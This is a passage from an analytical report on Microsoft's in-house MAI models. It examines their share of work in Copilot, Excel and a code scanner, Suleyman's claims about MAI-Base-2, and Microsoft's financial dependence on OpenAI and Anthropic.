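| GitHub Copilot | MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash | Option in the menu | About 6% of users in a month, for the older MAI Code Flash |
| Excel | A tuned MAI-Code-1-Flash in July, probably MAI Work Flash since November | Automatic mode can choose it | Tiny in early July |
| Outlook | Probably MAI Work Flash since November | Unclear | Tiny in early July |
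| PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2.5 for editing pictures, possibly MAI Work Flash for other work | Unclear | Unclear |
| Copilot Chat | Possibly MAI Work Flash | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft's code scanner | MAI Cyber | Microsoft's system assigns the work | Over 40% of scans in October |

### Security: the clearest share

The scanner's 40% is the most useful measure of replacement because it counts work rather than people, but MAI's share of the scanning may have been lower. In July, Suleyman said the small model handled up to 90% of tasks in the security system and a larger OpenAI model handled the rest. If the same split applied in October and all scans were about the same size, MAI did up to about 36% of the tasks.

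That share could rise. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Cyber 2 Flash, one of the models launched in November, beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the CyberGymE2E benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. A small model that good could take over some of the hard tasks that Microsoft used to send to OpenAI's model. But the result doesn't show that Microsoft has made that change, and Microsoft chose the benchmark.

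### Suleyman's claim about MAI-Base-2

Microsoft AI also announced on 15 October that it had finished pre-training a much larger upcoming model, MAI-Base-2. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's*, writes that Suleyman reportedly told staff at an internal meeting that MAI-Base-2 beat the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the computing OpenAI had used.

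MAI-Base-2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for each token. Microsoft trained it on about 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, or about 14.6 million chip-hours. Microsoft used half as many chips to train its earlier flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, which has less than half as many active parameters.

The comparison with OpenAI rests on private tests of how well each model predicts patterns. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology, so Suleyman's team could presumably test both models in the same way, but outsiders can't repeat the tests. A better score would also be weak evidence of which finished product is better. OpenAI had already put GPT-5.6 through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, while MAI-Base-2 was still going through it. GPT-5.6 was also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

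Suleyman's other comparison was with the Chinese company DeepSeek. Microsoft AI said publicly that MAI-Base-2 used its training computation 4 to 12 times as efficiently as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which Ehsan calls the best open base model. Suleyman gave staff the top figure, 12 times.

A model that is cheap to train can still be expensive to run. MAI-Base-2 has 80 billion active parameters and needs about 16 times as much computing per token as the small coding model that Microsoft adapted for Excel in July. It would therefore be an odd replacement for the small model on routine spreadsheet jobs. It makes more sense as a replacement for the large OpenAI and Anthropic models, or as a base for making smaller models.

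According to 东方财富网, Nadella told investors on 28 October that MAI-Base-2 would be the base for the company's next Thinking, Code and Cyber models. MAI Code 2 and MAI Cyber 2 Flash came out less than three weeks later and may be the first of these, though the timing is tight for a model that was still in post-training in mid-October. If MAI Code 2 uses the new base, its benchmark scores, which are close to those of GPT-6.1 Sol, would lend some support to Suleyman's claim, at least in coding.

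In November, Microsoft AI's website still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its reasoning model. Microsoft apparently hadn't yet released a finished general-purpose model built on MAI-Base-2, which would be the fairest test of what Suleyman told his staff.

Microsoft aims to catch up with leading models within three to six months of their release, which implies that it willustill need other companies' models or have to do without the newest capabilities in the meantime. In *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, AlphaSense's summary of the October call, the MAI models "approach" the leaders' capabilities, which is a weaker claim than matching them. A delay of three to six months matters less for office work, where the best model from a few months earlier may be good enough, than for difficult programming.

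### Microsoft's ties to OpenAI

Microsoft had a strong financial interest in OpenAI's success. At the end of 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of a Microsoft filing. By then it had paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. PYMNTS's *Microsoft's AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code* reports that the stake dates from the October 2025 restructuring.

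Investments in OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in July to September 2025 and increased it by $207 million a year later.

OpenAI is also a large customer, accounting for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in July to September 2026, about 11% of the total. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, calculated from the quarterly filing that this was more than Xbox brought in, more than search and advertising, and more than Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices together. The $10 billion includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). OpenAI had accounted for $24.1 billion in the entire previous fiscal year.

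OpenAI hadn't paid for all of this yet. It owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion at the end of June. It has agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services over the coming years.

In August, Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, highlighted an estimate that OpenAI accounted for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. A rough check gives a similar share. Ehsan puts Microsoft's AI business at an annual rate of more than $37 billion in early 2026, and $24.1 billion is 65% of that. The two dollar figures cover different periods and may not count the same things, so the match could be partly luck.

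Microsoft depends here on OpenAI's spending as a customer, not on its models. If Microsoft replaced every GPT model in Excel, OpenAI would still rent the same data centres. If OpenAI halved its spending, Microsoft would lose about $5 billion of revenue a quarter, and the savings from a cheaper model in Outlook wouldn't make up for it.

Nadella seemed aware of the problem. According to Millward, he complained in October about cloud companies that rely on "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity" and said he wanted a broad business. By some measures Microsoft has one. Hood said in July that nearly 90% of the year's cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier model companies. But the value of contracted work that Microsoft hadn't yet delivered to business customers grew 84% over the year, and only 25% excluding OpenAI.

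### Microsoft's ties to Anthropic

Microsoft's relationship with Anthropic is smaller but similarly mixed. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company, according to a news report reposted by invest24, and booked a $3.2 billion gain on the investment in April to June 2026. Suleyman wants to stop paying a company in which Microsoft owns shares. Because Anthropic has plenty of other customers, Microsoft can profit from Claude's success even if it uses Claude less.

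Microsoft was still using Claude. Excel's menu offered Claude models by name, and GitHub Copilot users could still choose them. AlphaSense notes that in October Nadella described OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as competing for individual coding tasks. His description suggests that he wasn't about to drop either company's models.

### Does Azure earn the same whichever model wins?

On the July call, Karl Keirstead of UBS asked how Microsoft gains from a shift towards open and custom models. Hood answered that Azure demand kept growing "no matter what model is chosen".

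Suppose a bank pays Microsoft $100,000 a month to run a customer-service agent on a GPT model through Azure. If the bank switches to an MAI model on Azure and its bill falls to $40,000, Microsoft keeps the customer but loses $60,000 in monthly revenue. Microsoft is better off only if the bank adds more agents or another customer wants the chips freed by the switch.

In 2026 demand for Azure exceeded supply, so there was always another customer for the chips. Hood's answer was good at the time, but it depends on that shortage. If there were a glut of chips, cheaper models could reduce Azure's revenue. Her answer also depends on the bank staying on Azure when it changes models, and the bank could buy Claude from Amazon or Google instead.

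The October results fit Hood's account. Nadella credited better OpenAI models with helping Azure's OpenAI business, while revenue from open-source models on Foundry had grown tenfold, according to 东方财富网. Foundry's total revenue more than tripled in a year.

Hood was talking about selling computing to customers. In Excel or Outlook, Microsoft pays for the computing itself, so the choice of model directly affects its costs. This is why Microsoft is willing to sell Claude to a bank while trying to use less of it in its own products.

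### Replacement, cheaper option or bargaining power?

Microsoft had not fully replaced OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by December 2026. The new MAI models joined them in GitHub Copilot without displacing them, and Nadella was aiming to follow the leading models by several months. Some people see the MAI models as the start of a full replacement. The best evidence for this view is Suleyman's remark about eliminating the cost of Anthropic, and replacement may well be his ambition. MAI-Base-2 also looks like the kind of model Microsoft would need for it, and in November Microsoft AI gave its mission as building "the very best models in the world".

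The evidence fits better with MAI being a cheaper option alongside OpenAI and Anthropic models than with it replacing them. Microsoft uses a small model for routine requests where it can, keeps a larger one for the rest, and lets programmers choose. This matches what Nadella wrote in July. To a user, it can still look like replacement, because someone who asks Excel only simple questions may get every answer from an MAI model.

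Nadella could still truthfully say that all three were part of the system even if Microsoft moved 95% of requests to MAI and kept GPT and Claude for the hardest 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose business, though perhaps less than the percentages suggest, since hard requests use more tokens.

Bargaining power is the hardest explanation to test, because MAI could give Microsoft leverage even if its share stayed small. Suppose Microsoft pays Anthropic $100 million a year for Claude in its products and could move 60% of that work to MAI without users minding. Anthropic might then offer a 20% discount rather than risk losing $60 million, and Microsoft would save $20 million without moving any work to MAI.

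Ehsan argues that MAI-Base-2 limits OpenAI's bargaining power while OpenAI continues to spend on Azure. This is plausible, but showing that it had happened would require knowing what Microsoft pays its suppliers and why the price changed. A fall in public prices wouldn't be enough. OpenAI halved the price of GPT-6.1 Terra in the autumn, according to dasTECHNO, but any of its many other competitors could have prompted the cut.

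The threat is also weaker for hard tasks, where MAI models are least able to replace other models. Microsoft doesn't need much leverage over OpenAI yet, since it can use OpenAI's models until 2032. A strong model of its own would be most useful in the years just before then, when the two companies would have to agree on new terms.
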